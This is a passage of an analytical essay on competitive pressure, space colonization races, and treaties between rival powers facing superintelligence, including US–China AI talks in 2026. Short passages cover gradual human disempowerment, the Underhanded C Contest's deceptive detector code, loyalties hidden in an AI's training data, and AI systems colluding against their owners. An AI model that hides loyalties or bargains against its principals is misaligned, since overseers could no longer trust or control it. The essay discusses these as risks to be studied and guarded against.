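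The third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they contribute. Suppose a million people would each value its survival at 1,000, and a fund could guarantee it if each of them gave 100. If they all paid, each would gain 900. But if one person's contribution raised the chance of success by only a millionth, that person would pay 100 for an expected benefit of 0.001, so most people would keep their money and the fund would fail.

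Democratic government can help with this, because a leader who needs millions of votes can often win them most cheaply by providing things everyone can use. That works within one country, but rival countries would face the fund's problem again, since each could leave the cost to the others. Goldstein and Salib also warn that if every AI could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters, and elections would no longer push leaders to provide public goods. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that simply serve particular people, or putting some decisions beyond the reach of an ordinary majority.

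Their case shows that competition need not ruin a chosen course if someone sets the rules well. But unless rival powers also agree on rules for one another, a country with excellent markets at home could lose ground to one that cares only about growth.

### Costly practices that survive

If competition were as strict as this argument suggests, it should already have removed many things that exist today. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which is generally safer than fossil fuels but more heavily restricted in many countries. Loosening the restrictions would probably let those countries use more energy and avoid some of the medical bills and lost working hours that pollution causes. He also mentions features of constitutions and world religions that have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit. Goldstein and Salib add that Marx predicted falling wages and growing concentrations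 of power under industrial capitalism. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, and Goldstein and Salib credit markets and democratic reforms for the increase.

Some practices that look wasteful may be useful. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi describes caribou hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to hunt. The ritual may have helped them by making their choices random, which kept the caribou from learning which places to avoid. A religion that seems wasteful to an outsider could likewise help its followers cooperate. If so, its persistence would be weaker evidence that societies can survive while ignoring competition.

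Assadi accepts that choice matters more in the modern world than it did for early farmers, but he gives two reasons why this may not last. The first is that incomes are far above subsistence only because economies have grown faster than populations. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present period a "dreamtime", when people can afford false beliefs and unprofitable habits. Assadi thinks growth must eventually slow, because the laws of nature probably set a best possible method for most tasks, and each improvement brings people closer to it. If population kept growing after that, people might again have little beyond what they needed to survive.

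A chosen course is most vulnerable to population growth. People in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, but small groups with high birth rates might eventually outnumber everyone else. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community whose women had about nine children each. Assadi is unsure about this argument and recommends a paper that disputes it. The argument is stronger for digital minds, because they could copy themselves almost instantly and would have no childhood. Bostrom calculates that if a government guaranteed every upload an income but allowed unlimited copying, it would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

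Assadi's other reason is that selection takes time to spread the practices that suit a given level of technology, and recently each level has given way to the next before that could happen. If progress slowed down, selection could catch up. This suggests that competitive pressure might be fairly weak during a rapid transition to superintelligence and grow stronger afterwards. But digital minds could also speed up selection, since a successful one could have a million copies within days.

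Assadi also sees a problem with trying to prevent value erosion, the permanent loss of much of the future's potential value to competitive pressure. The danger seems greatest if decision-makers have little power over the course of history, but then their efforts to prevent it would probably fail. This problem applies to plans for a singleton as well as plans for a treaty. Assadi does not conclude that the effort is hopeless, because earlier societies lacked the means to choose their future, and new technology, such as AI systems with stable goals, might provide them.

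## Whether good aims are a competitive handicap

Competition erodes good aims only if pursuing them makes agents less competitive, which is the second premise of the argument for a singleton. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend time and resources on love and art while their rivals put everything into growth. But people who want a future full of love and art could compete as hard as anyone for a thousand years, then devote what they had gained to love and art. If that works, good aims don't handicap people who are willing to wait.

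### When nobody needs human labour

One reason to expect humane aims to lose out is that humans may lose control of their civilization. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen bit by bit, without any AI system trying to seize power. On their account, economies and states serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and consumers have money to spend mainly because about 60% of GDP goes to workers. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

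AI could remove this dependence everywhere. A company that kept strict human oversight of its decisions would lose business to companies that didn't, and a country that relied on humans for defence and economic planning would fall behind others. The obvious remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. If wages disappear and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI profits, people will rely on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people stay wealthy but the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent these outcomes.

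*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while economies still needed human judgement, people would keep some of their leverage. But over the very long run, it seems safer to assume that machines will do almost every job better than biological humans.

Human values may be able to compete even if humans can't, because the worker, the person whose values direct the work, and the thing that person values can all be different. For example, a donor might pay a restorer to repair a fresco. The donor can't do the repair and the fresco can't act, but the fresco survives because the donor has money and the restorer is skilled. Similarly, people could own AI systems that trade, negotiate and fight better than any human, and spend the proceeds on things that will never earn a return.

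A lot would have to go right for people to stay in the donor's position. They would need AI systems that reliably pursue their owners' aims, and building such systems may take extra time and reduce performance. AI safety researchers call this an alignment tax. Another disadvantage comes from the content of the aims, and it would remain even if engineers could give an AI any aim with no loss of time or performance. An AI that never deceives anyone on its owner's behalf gives up whatever deception would have gained, however capable the AI is. Much of the worry about gradual disempowerment is about this second disadvantage. Even if every AI were perfectly obedient, owners who spent heavily on human comfort or human oversight would lose ground to owners who didn't.

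This framing leaves out part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Citizens with perfectly obedient AI assistants could still lose their votes and property to a state that no longer needed them. They would lose them because someone else controlled the army, and having aims that were less of a competitive handicap wouldn't have prevented it.

### Waste that nobody wants

Competition sometimes produces an outcome that is worse for every competitor than another they could have reached. In an arms race, two countries might each spend a tenth of their output on weapons and end up no safer than if each had spent a twentieth. Such a race hinders bad aims as well as good ones, since a dictator who wants palaces has to buy missiles instead.

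Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out how far this kind of waste could go in space. In his model, "seeds" travel to "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies, and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce property rights on a frontier moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. A colony that stays longer at its oasis builds up more resources and can launch more seeds, but it falls behind colonies that leave sooner. The growth from one generation to the next, when there are still plenty of empty oases, is:

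new colonies per colony = seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive the journey

Suppose each colony at the very front of the wave founds more than one new colony on average. Then some colonists can trade growth for speed by leaving a little earlier or flying a little farther, and their descendants will pull ahead and become the new front. This repeats until, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches founds another colony. The colonists at the front have then turned all their growth into speed.

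Losses can be so large that only one of the trillion seeds a colony launches survives the journey. Colonists would therefore devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If the chance of destruction is the same in every light year, halving it raises the odds of surviving the whole trip from one in a trillion to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds would yield as many survivors on average as a trillion ordinary ones. Very few colonists stay behind the front to develop the areas the wave has passed. Most who fall behind hurry to catch up, leaving large amounts of resources unused.

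Colonists who wanted to live well at their oases would all gain from a slower pace. But Hanson also assumes that colonists' values are varied or changeable enough for selection to act on them, so the front eventually consists of colonists who behave as if speed mattered most. Even if everyone favored an agreement to slow down at the start of the race, almost nobody at the front might favor it by the end. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says that the strategies and goals that prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

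An agreement would also have to take effect before any colonists left. In a March 1998 email exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson pointed out that property rights would slow colonization if they affected it at all. Anyone who went faster than permitted would then be very hard to catch, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with the size of their lead.

The result depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a paper on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances between settlements. If probes could travel much farther between settlements, there would be only a few generations, and pressure to burn resources would have less time to build up.

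Hanson's model also implies that colonists who care about keeping up with the front should not leave home in earnest until growth there starts to slow, because waiting multiplies the seeds they can send. For the two blocs that want to delay settling space, launching early may therefore be worth less than it seems while their economies are still speeding up. The finding assumes that the earliest colonists already have the preferences that selection would later favour, and a bloc that mainly wanted to claim nearby territory might still prefer to launch early.

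### Copying a rival's strategy

A power that can't get an agreement could do what its rivals do. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, agents with good aims can copy any strategy their rivals use, so they have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board. The second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could place a stone anywhere and then copy that strategy, and an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Paul Christiano (2019) discusses the corresponding idea about AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*.

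People with good aims could plausibly keep their share of the world's resources by copying a ruthless competitor. Suppose a ruthless power owns a tenth of those resources and people with good aims own the rest. If those people formed nine groups, each as large as the ruthless power, and each group did exactly what it did, there would be no reason to expect the ruthless power to end up with more than any of them. People with good aims would still own about nine-tenths of what was left. However, copying protects only their share, which might not amount to much if all ten spent most of their resources on weapons.

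In 2013, Christiano argued that "what natural selection selects for is patience", not selfishness as such (quoted at length in Tomasik 2013, *The Future of Darwinism*). Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has good reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack, and so does someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Generous people have often lost out, he thought, because they help others straight away, while ambitious people invest in power. Patient investors earn higher returns, and people who care about politics a century from now will work to influence politics then instead of trying to win today's contests.

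Tomasik accepts that patience could keep altruism from dying out, but doubts that it gives altruists an advantage. Selfish people who expect to live for billions of years will also be patient. Corporations and wealthy people who look only a few years ahead can still be very strategic, and he doesn't see how caring about events in a million years would help anyone displace them. He also thinks that much present-day altruism comes from emotions that competition could eliminate. Deliberate, patient altruists might survive that competition, but he expects them to be a minority.

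He notes that Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space colonization in 2012. If two neighbouring civilizations start spreading at the same time, and one wants happy people while the other only wants to spread, the first can send out probes just as fast as the second and program them to start creating happy lives once there is nothing worthwhile left to claim. A probe already has to carry a huge amount of scientific and navigational data, so the extra instructions would add almost nothing to its weight. If they slowed it down by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. At close to the speed of light, that is about four days, which would matter far less than the distance between one star and the next.

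Even so small a difference would decide the race if it went on forever, but the race has to end because the universe's expansion is moving distant galaxies out of reach. As the unclaimed territory runs out, the civilization that wants happy people has less and less reason to use up resources to expand faster, so it can stop early and keep more for later.

If the two civilizations ended up with equal shares of resources, the result could be about half as good as if the first had taken everything. This assumes that value rises in proportion to resources and that the expanding rival creates nothing good or bad. Half is the threshold in MacAskill's definition of viatopia, so an even split with such a rival would be just about acceptable if the first civilization put its half to the best possible use. The split would not be acceptable if the rival's half contained a great deal of suffering.

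Patience is a partial answer to Bostrom's argument, but his eudaemonic agents would have to give up most of what they enjoy for a very long time and still want those things when the competition ended. They would also have to be able to keep whatever they had claimed.

### Where copying fails

Both players in Hex can make the same moves, but a power with good aims may have fewer options than its rivals, or may have to give up more to use them.

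Moral limits on means are a familiar competitive handicap, because a ruthless rival can lie, steal and break treaties. Honesty also has advantages, since other powers will trade with and confide in a power they trust. These advantages are greatest when there are many future dealings and potential partners. If a power could win the whole contest by breaking one promise, nobody would be left to punish it for doing so.

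Copying a rival's methods might also ruin what a power was competing for. The most productive economy might use vast numbers of digital workers who suffer. Tomasik thinks suffering seems to play an important part in rapid learning, and that minds under less competitive pressure might not need to learn so fast. If he is right, a power that refused to train its systems in painful ways might learn more slowly than its rival. If it did train them that way, it would keep up but cause the kind of harm it wanted to prevent.

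Protecting people also takes a lot of resources. Humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and they are easy to kill. A power that cares about them has to defend cities and farmland, while a rival made up entirely of software could hide copies of itself in many places. The rival could also threaten the humans to extract concessions. The power protecting them could not respond with a similar threat if the rival had nothing comparable to lose.

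Keeping values stable is also a handicap. The aims of minds that learn can drift even when error checking works, so a power that cared about this would have to test its successors carefully and sometimes hold back useful improvements. A rival that didn't care what its successors wanted could skip the tests and adopt the improvements. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and a power with less persuasive values would then keep losing supporters.

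The two blocs' fifty-year delay is itself a handicap of this sort, because a less cautious rival would start at once. The rival might later regret this, even by its own standards, but it would already hold the territory. Shulman's argument suggests a partial remedy. A bloc could immediately send out probes with orders to claim star systems and leave them untouched until new instructions arrived. It would then keep its share and still have fifty years to reflect. But it would lose the chance to reflect on how to divide space before anyone owned it, which is one of MacAskill's reasons for wanting a delay. It would also have to trust probes it could no longer recall.

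A rival that wants expansion for its own sake is harder to deal with. Suppose that using up a whole galaxy would make the next wave of probes 1% faster. Someone who wanted to fill that galaxy with happy people wouldn't do it, and neither would someone who wanted to fill it with statues, so those two could agree to hold back. A pure expander would go ahead, because the extra speed is worth more to it than anything it could do with the galaxy. Similarly, a rival that liked weapons for their own sake would continue an arms race, because it would have no wish to save money by disarming.

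Hardly anyone today wants money, territory or military strength as ends in themselves. But people and institutions that come to value them this way never divert resources from competition to other goals, so selection could gradually shift values in that direction. The danger depends on whether powerful agents with such values appear. Agents with good aims are very unlikely to be able to compete with every conceivable rival, but they might be able to compete with the rivals that are likely to exist.

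### How much a pure expander would destroy

The loss depends heavily on whether a settled star system is easy to defend. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it is, and that pure expanders would take everything otherwise. The expected loss is then about 20% of the future's value. This assumes that the expanders gain nothing if settled systems are easy to defend, but they could still claim territory that nobody had reached. If they got a tenth of the future's value that way, the expected loss would rise to 28%. The calculation also leaves out any suffering the expanders cause and any weapon that could destroy territory without conquering it.

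A world of pure expanders might also be better than it sounds. Its inhabitants would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and keep ahead of intelligent rivals. If any mind that can reason about itself and its surroundings is conscious, such a world would be full of conscious beings. It might keep changing as they found new ways to compete, and they might cooperate a good deal. Cells joined to form bodies, and, as Tomasik points out, animals that cooperated with their neighbours tended to outcompete completely selfish ones.

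Yet cooperation of this kind mainly benefits those who have something to offer. Humans cooperate with one another on a huge scale while treating many other animals very badly. Tomasik expects cooperation among powerful agents to last and even grow stronger, but he is unsure whether anyone will keep caring about the powerless. The most competitive minds also might not be conscious, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario.

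Tomasik is wary of dramatic predictions in either direction, since people can often make convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions. His starting guess is that the long-run balance between altruists and egoists will resemble the balance among powerful people today. That future would disappoint altruists, though it would be much better than extinction.

### Which handicaps an agreement could remove

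Rivals can often bargain even when they don't share values. Suppose a rival gains 2 from a painful way of training AI systems, and another power would pay up to 10 to prevent the suffering. Any payment between 2 and 10 leaves both better off. The rival doesn't have to care about suffering, as long as it doesn't want suffering for its own sake. But a rival that expects payment may adopt a cruel method just to be paid to stop, so a ban agreed in advance would be safer than case-by-case payments.

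| Handicap | What an agreement could do | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Arms races and wasteful expansion | Let everyone spend less and keep the same relative position | Each party needs to know that the others are complying |
| Moral limits on means | Ban the worst means for everyone | Parties without scruples find it easier to cheat |
| Competitive methods that cause suffering | Ban them, or compensate those who give them up | A rival that values cruelty has no reason to accept |
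| Vulnerable people | Put inhabited places off limits | A rival could still threaten to attack them |
| The cost of keeping values stable | Require everyone to test successors to the same standard | Values may change in ways the tests miss |
| Less cautious rivals | Set a common waiting period | An overconfident power may see no need to wait |
| Rivals that want only expansion | Divide territory, if war would slow everyone down | The rival will still burn whatever it holds |

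The last of these is the only case in which the two sides' basic goals are opposed. A pure expander might accept a border if fighting would lose it more territory than it gained, but nothing except further expansion would persuade it to slow down. Other powers would have to prevent anyone from creating such an agent, stop it while it was still weak, or contain it by force. They would have to treat a rival that valued cruelty for its own sake the same way.

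Prevention on this scale could mean limits on reproduction, space settlement or military growth, and close inspection of anyone able to build a new kind of mind. The authorities would suppress some newcomers for what they might later become. They would also have to watch for the same tendencies among themselves, without stopping the learning and experimentation that help a society improve its values. If they got this wrong, they could produce stagnation or tyranny. Still, some constraint looks necessary if agents that care only about power could take over most of the accessible universe, because competition alone would give them no reason to stop.

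The two blocs are in a better position. Both would like to wait fifty years, so neither is a pure expander, and both would rather avoid a wasteful race. They might still disagree about how to divide the stars, but they can bargain over that. The delay depends mainly on whether each can rely on the other's promise to wait.

Suppose, however, that a company or a breakaway faction inside one bloc secretly builds an AI whose only goal is to spread. Neither bloc could win its cooperation by offering it a share of a better future, and if Hanson is right, the resources needed to catch its probes rise steeply as their lead grows. The blocs would have to find the AI before it launched any probes. They could agree to search for such projects together without putting anyone in charge of both blocs, but each would have to let the other's inspectors into its most secret laboratories.

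## Whether rival powers could bind themselves by agreement

The two blocs could keep their fifty-year delay without a common ruler if each could rely on the other's promise. The third premise of the argument for a singleton is that independent powers cannot reliably bind one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many exceptions to a similar assumption about villagers. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had assumed in his 1968 essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. Ostrom's exceptions include farmers in Switzerland and Japan, who have protected common land from overuse for centuries without a state to make them do it.

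### Fishing grounds and the ozone layer

Assadi takes one of his main examples of coordination from Ostrom's work. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of fishing licences. They also divided the fishing area into numbered locations, spaced so that boats at one did not reduce the catch at the next. The fishers drew lots for their starting places and moved over by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots.

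The fishers largely enforced the rotation themselves. A fisher who sneaked into a good location would meet the person whose turn it was, who had every reason to arrive early and object. The others would take that person's side because they would want the same help on their own turn. A successful cheat gained only one day's catch and had to go on living among the people he had cheated. By Ostrom's account, the fishers left a copy of the agreed list with the mayor and the local police, so the state was at least in the background. Assadi's claim that the system needed no outside power is therefore nearly, but not entirely, right.

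States have no police to enforce their agreements, yet they have sometimes cooperated too. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. This was easier because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and were developing substitutes. It also helped that members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and that rich members helped poor ones pay for the change.

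The treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The episode slowed the recovery of the ozone layer a little, but it didn't give China any power over other countries. A secret AI project that ran for five years could decide the contest before anyone found it. Superintelligence also has no good substitute as a source of military strength, although narrower AI systems might supply many of its medical and economic benefits.

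So the two successes don't show that superintelligent rivals could restrain each other, but they suggest that such rivals would need to notice a breach early, while the cheat has gained very little from it.

Early detection could make waiting the better choice in the earlier illustration, where each bloc gets 10 if both wait and 4 if both race. If going first is worth 12, each bloc does better by racing. But suppose inspectors could spot a launch within a month, and each bloc kept its own rockets ready. With machines that double every month, the cheat would have twice its rival's stock when the rival started, compared with 4,096 times as much after a year's head start. Going first might then be worth only 6, and the bloc that had waited might still get 3. With those payoffs, a bloc does better by waiting if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to wait too.

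Nobody enforces anything in this example, and the blocs need very little trust. But the example depends on rocket launches being easy to see. If the decisive step were training a new AI system inside a data centre, a rival might not see it, or might see it too late to respond.

### Why rational rivals fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer. Some wars come from mistakes. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had realised they were starting a total war, and AI advisers might prevent such errors. But Fearon found two obstacles to a settlement that could lead even clear-headed leaders to fight.

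Suppose sides A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10), so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both of them than war. If the prize can't be split, as with Fearon's example of a throne, they could hold a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning.

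The first obstacle is private information. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.75, while B thinks A's chance is 0.5. A won't accept less than 65. B expects to get 40 by fighting, so it won't offer more than 60, and no deal is possible. A could tell B about the weapon, but B would suspect a bluff, and if A proved that the weapon existed, B might learn enough to build a defence. In this example, bargaining must fail if A's estimate of its own chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than B's estimate of it, because the war would cost them 20 in total.

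The second obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose they settle, and the territory A gains raises its chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.85. A can then demand at least 75, because that is what it would now get by fighting, and B would be left with at most 25. B can get 30 by fighting today, so it fights, although both sides would be better off if A took 60 and never asked for more. A may be sincere when it promises to stop at 60, but B has no way to hold a stronger A to the promise, and A's next government may not feel bound by it.

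A smaller shift in power needn't lead to war. If A's chance rose only to 0.75, A could insist on 65, which might leave B with 35. B is certain to do better by fighting at once only if the shift is larger than 20 points, which is again the combined cost of the war. (This ignores whatever B enjoys before A returns with new demands. If B could get enough of the prize up front, it might accept a worse deal later.)

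The two blocs should therefore worry about fast progress in AI even if neither wants to attack. A bloc that expects its rival to have far better systems next year can't expect this year's settlement to last, and it may prefer to act while it still can. Very destructive weapons have the opposite effect because they make war more damaging for both sides, so the weaker side will tolerate a larger shift in power before it fights.

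### Proving something without revealing it

A government often can't prove its strength without losing some of it. The United States might want to show a rival that enough of its nuclear missiles would survive a surprise attack to strike back. It could reveal where its submarines are, but then the submarines might not survive.

Assadi hopes that a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could help. It convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In a common illustration, a woman has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty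 times in a row would be less than one in a million. So if she answers correctly all twenty times, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

A proof like this works well for facts that are already inside a computer. To prove something about missiles or AI chips, somebody has to measure them, and both sides have to trust the measuring device. Designers of nuclear inspections have proposed an "information barrier" for this. A detector measures an object that may be a warhead and shows the inspectors only a "yes" or a "no", so they learn nothing about the warhead's design.

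The 2015 Underhanded C Contest tested how easily someone could corrupt such a device. Contestants write code that looks innocent to expert judges but does something malicious. That year the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, on a scenario in which two countries dismantle warheads under inspection. Contestants had to write detector software that behaved properly in tests but later accepted objects that were not real warheads, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had secretly kept. The winner's program changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass.

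That result is discouraging because the program was short and the judges knew someone was trying to fool them. Lennart Heim, a researcher whom Assadi cites, points out that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal verification, a mathematical check that a program meets its specification. But two governments that write a program together could still misunderstand what it does. AI reviewers might catch tricks that human judges miss, but an equally capable AI could invent tricks that are harder to catch.

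Other facts are hard to prove because they are in somebody's head. A leader who really would go to war over an island cannot reliably show it, because a bluffing leader would say the same things. Better lie detectors might change this, as might artificial decision-makers if outsiders could inspect their intentions. People already work hard to seem trustworthy, so Assadi expects future powers to pay for technology that makes them easier to trust. But he thinks it is far too early to be confident that technology will help honest parties more than deceivers.

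### Deposits and treaty bots

Verification only lets each side check whether the other is keeping its promise. To deal with the commitment problem, a power needs a way to make breaking the promise unattractive or impossible.

Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty first deposit a large sum of money, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. Assadi notes that peace treaties could work the same way. In the illustration, A settles for 60, becomes stronger, and could then get 75 by going to war, a gain of 15. If A had deposited 20 and would lose it by attacking, war would leave it worse off, so B could safely sign.

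The deposit has to be somewhere that A can't reach. A neutral bank would work only if A couldn't seize the bank or intimidate its directors. Cryptographic services that hold money in escrow without a bank already exist, although people mostly use them for ransomware and other crimes. The larger problem is that no deposit is big enough to deter a bloc that could take over the world by breaking the treaty, because it could then take its money back.

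Bostrom and Carl Shulman propose something more ambitious, that rivals jointly build machines to enforce their agreement. Assadi calls these "treaty bots". A treaty bot could physically stop a bloc from launching early, whereas a deposit only gives the bloc a reason not to. The bot would have to be powerful enough to overcome either bloc, and each bloc would have to be sure that the other hadn't built a hidden loyalty into it.

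This is a much harder form of the problem from the Underhanded C Contest. Engineers don't write today's most capable AI systems line by line. They train them on huge amounts of data, which produces billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read a program. A saboteur could hide a loyalty in the training data without touching the code. It would help if the blocs watched each other at every stage of the training, but each would also learn a great deal about how the other builds AI. Alternatively, each could build its own bot and require both bots to approve any use of force. But if each bot serves the bloc that built it, neither will approve force against its own side, and the blocs still won't be able to enforce their agreement.

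Building the treaty bot also poses a commitment problem. The bot protects neither bloc while it is being built, and a bloc that is pulling ahead may delay the project until it can dictate the terms. The blocs would probably have to hand over power in small steps, so that none shifted the balance enough to make an attack worthwhile.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can make a kind of commitment that governments can't, because a program can show another program exactly how it will decide. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the consequences in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

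Take the two blocs in the case where going first is worth 12, so that each would normally race. Now suppose that each bloc hands the decision to a program, and that each program can read the other's code before it acts. Both blocs submit the same short program:

*If the other program's code is identical to mine, wait. Otherwise, race.*

Two copies of this program will both wait, so each bloc gets 10. If one bloc submits a different program, the other bloc's program will race, and the bloc that switched can get at most 4. Neither gains by switching, so each can expect the other to wait, even though they don't trust each other and there is no higher authority over them.

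The simple version is fragile, since an extra space in one program's code would start a race. Mihály Bárász and colleagues fixed this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) by designing programs that cooperate if they can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with them, so the two no longer have to be identical. A harder problem is that each program must actually control what its government does. A government could show its rival one program and run another, or switch the program off when the time came to wait. To prevent this, each bloc would need inspectors at the other's launch sites and computers, with all the problems that inspection brings.

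AI systems that made their own decisions might not have this difficulty. Some writers expect them to share their code, modify themselves so that they can't break their promises, and coordinate almost perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act together as if they were one. If so, premise 3 would be false for a world run by such systems.

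Assadi doubts that the evidence supports this much confidence. If advanced AI systems are scaled-up versions of today's, they may understand their own code about as well as we understand our brains. A system that can't tell from its code what it will do in ten years can't use that code to prove its future behavior to a rival. It might redesign itself to be easier to understand, so that other systems would be more willing to deal with it. It is an open question whether it could do this without losing much of its ability. If it couldn't, a power that made itself trustworthy would become vulnerable to rivals that stayed opaque.

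Even perfect coordination between AI systems might not help the blocs. Two systems that could trust each other completely but were not fully loyal to their owners might reach a bargain that served their own interests.

### Bargaining between moral views

All these devices require a deal that both sides would like to make. Assadi gives several reasons to think such deals could become easier to find.

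Prosperity could make rival powers more willing to bargain. A richer neighbour is a more tempting target, but someone who is already rich gains less from each extra dollar. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel, who argues from evidence about how quickly people become satisfied that the second effect is stronger. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, doubling a country's wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing whether the country is rich or poor. But the rich country has more wellbeing to lose if its attack fails, so it should be more willing to bargain. Assadi notes that this depends on the psychology of modern humans, which later decision-makers may not share.

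People's moral and political aims could also become more alike. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each print pamphlets for the public good. They won't share a printing press, so together they produce fewer pamphlets than two people who agreed would. Much of their disagreement may be about which policies work, and better social science could narrow it. If there are moral facts that people can discover, people might come to agree on them, as physicists agree about physics. Even if there are none, people who reflect on their values in similar ways might reach similar conclusions. But people might also start with different values, or reflect in different ways, and never agree.

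Rival powers with different values can still trade. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition can succeed without everyone going ashore, because the crew can send out smaller boats. Similarly, a few people with the right moral view might get most of what they want by trading with everybody else. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside the possibility that those people would win by force, because they see no reason to think that people with better values are better at fighting. They expect a future without trade and compromise to have little value, so a failure to bargain could do great damage even if it never led to a war.

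The essay *Convergence and Compromise* treats threats as a separate problem for this kind of trade. A power that cares about suffering can pay a rival to give up a painful way of training AI systems, and both gain. But the rival could also threaten to create suffering minds it has no use for, just to extract payment. The first power would then be worse off than if it had no one to trade with, or if the rival had never learned what it cared about.

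Better ways of making promises could make this problem worse, because a machine that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. The usual defence is to commit in advance never to give in, so that nobody gains by making threats. This fails if the other side has already committed to carrying out its threat. Each side then has a reason to commit first and to avoid learning whether the other has committed. If both do so, the threatened harm happens even though nobody wanted it.

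Carried-out threats would not have to be common to matter. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve between four and ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. If the powers used 95% of all resources in the best possible way and the other 5% to carry out threats that had failed, the future would be worth 75% of the best feasible one with a weight of four, but only 45% with a weight of ten. The latter is below the 50% that MacAskill and Moorhouse require for a "mostly-great future".

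A treaty that allowed trade between moral views would therefore have to ban extortion, which can be hard to tell from trade. A power that gets something in return for giving up a cruel practice is trading if it would have used the practice anyway and extorting if not, and only that power may know which it is doing. Rivals could probably still agree to ban the clearest cases, such as creating minds to torture them. None of this helps with a rival that wants cruelty or expansion for its own sake.

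### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China are the closest match to the two blocs today, and they have agreed to very little so far. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

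Officials had already held a first round earlier that month, with the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in charge. The next was due by the end of November. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, both governments confirmed the date as 27 November. No English-language report seems to confirm that the meeting went ahead.

The incident channel could reduce the danger from private information. If an AI agent built in one country broke into hospital computers in the other, a quick call might stop the victims from mistaking an accident for an attack. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The channel would not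 address the commitment problem, since neither government has promised to refrain from anything.

The closest they have come to such a promise concerns weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi had reached an understanding with Joe Biden that covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

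Neither government has said what would count as human involvement or how the other could check it. An officer who approves every target a second after the machine suggests it could count as involved, and a foreign inspector would have trouble telling that officer from one who had considered each target.

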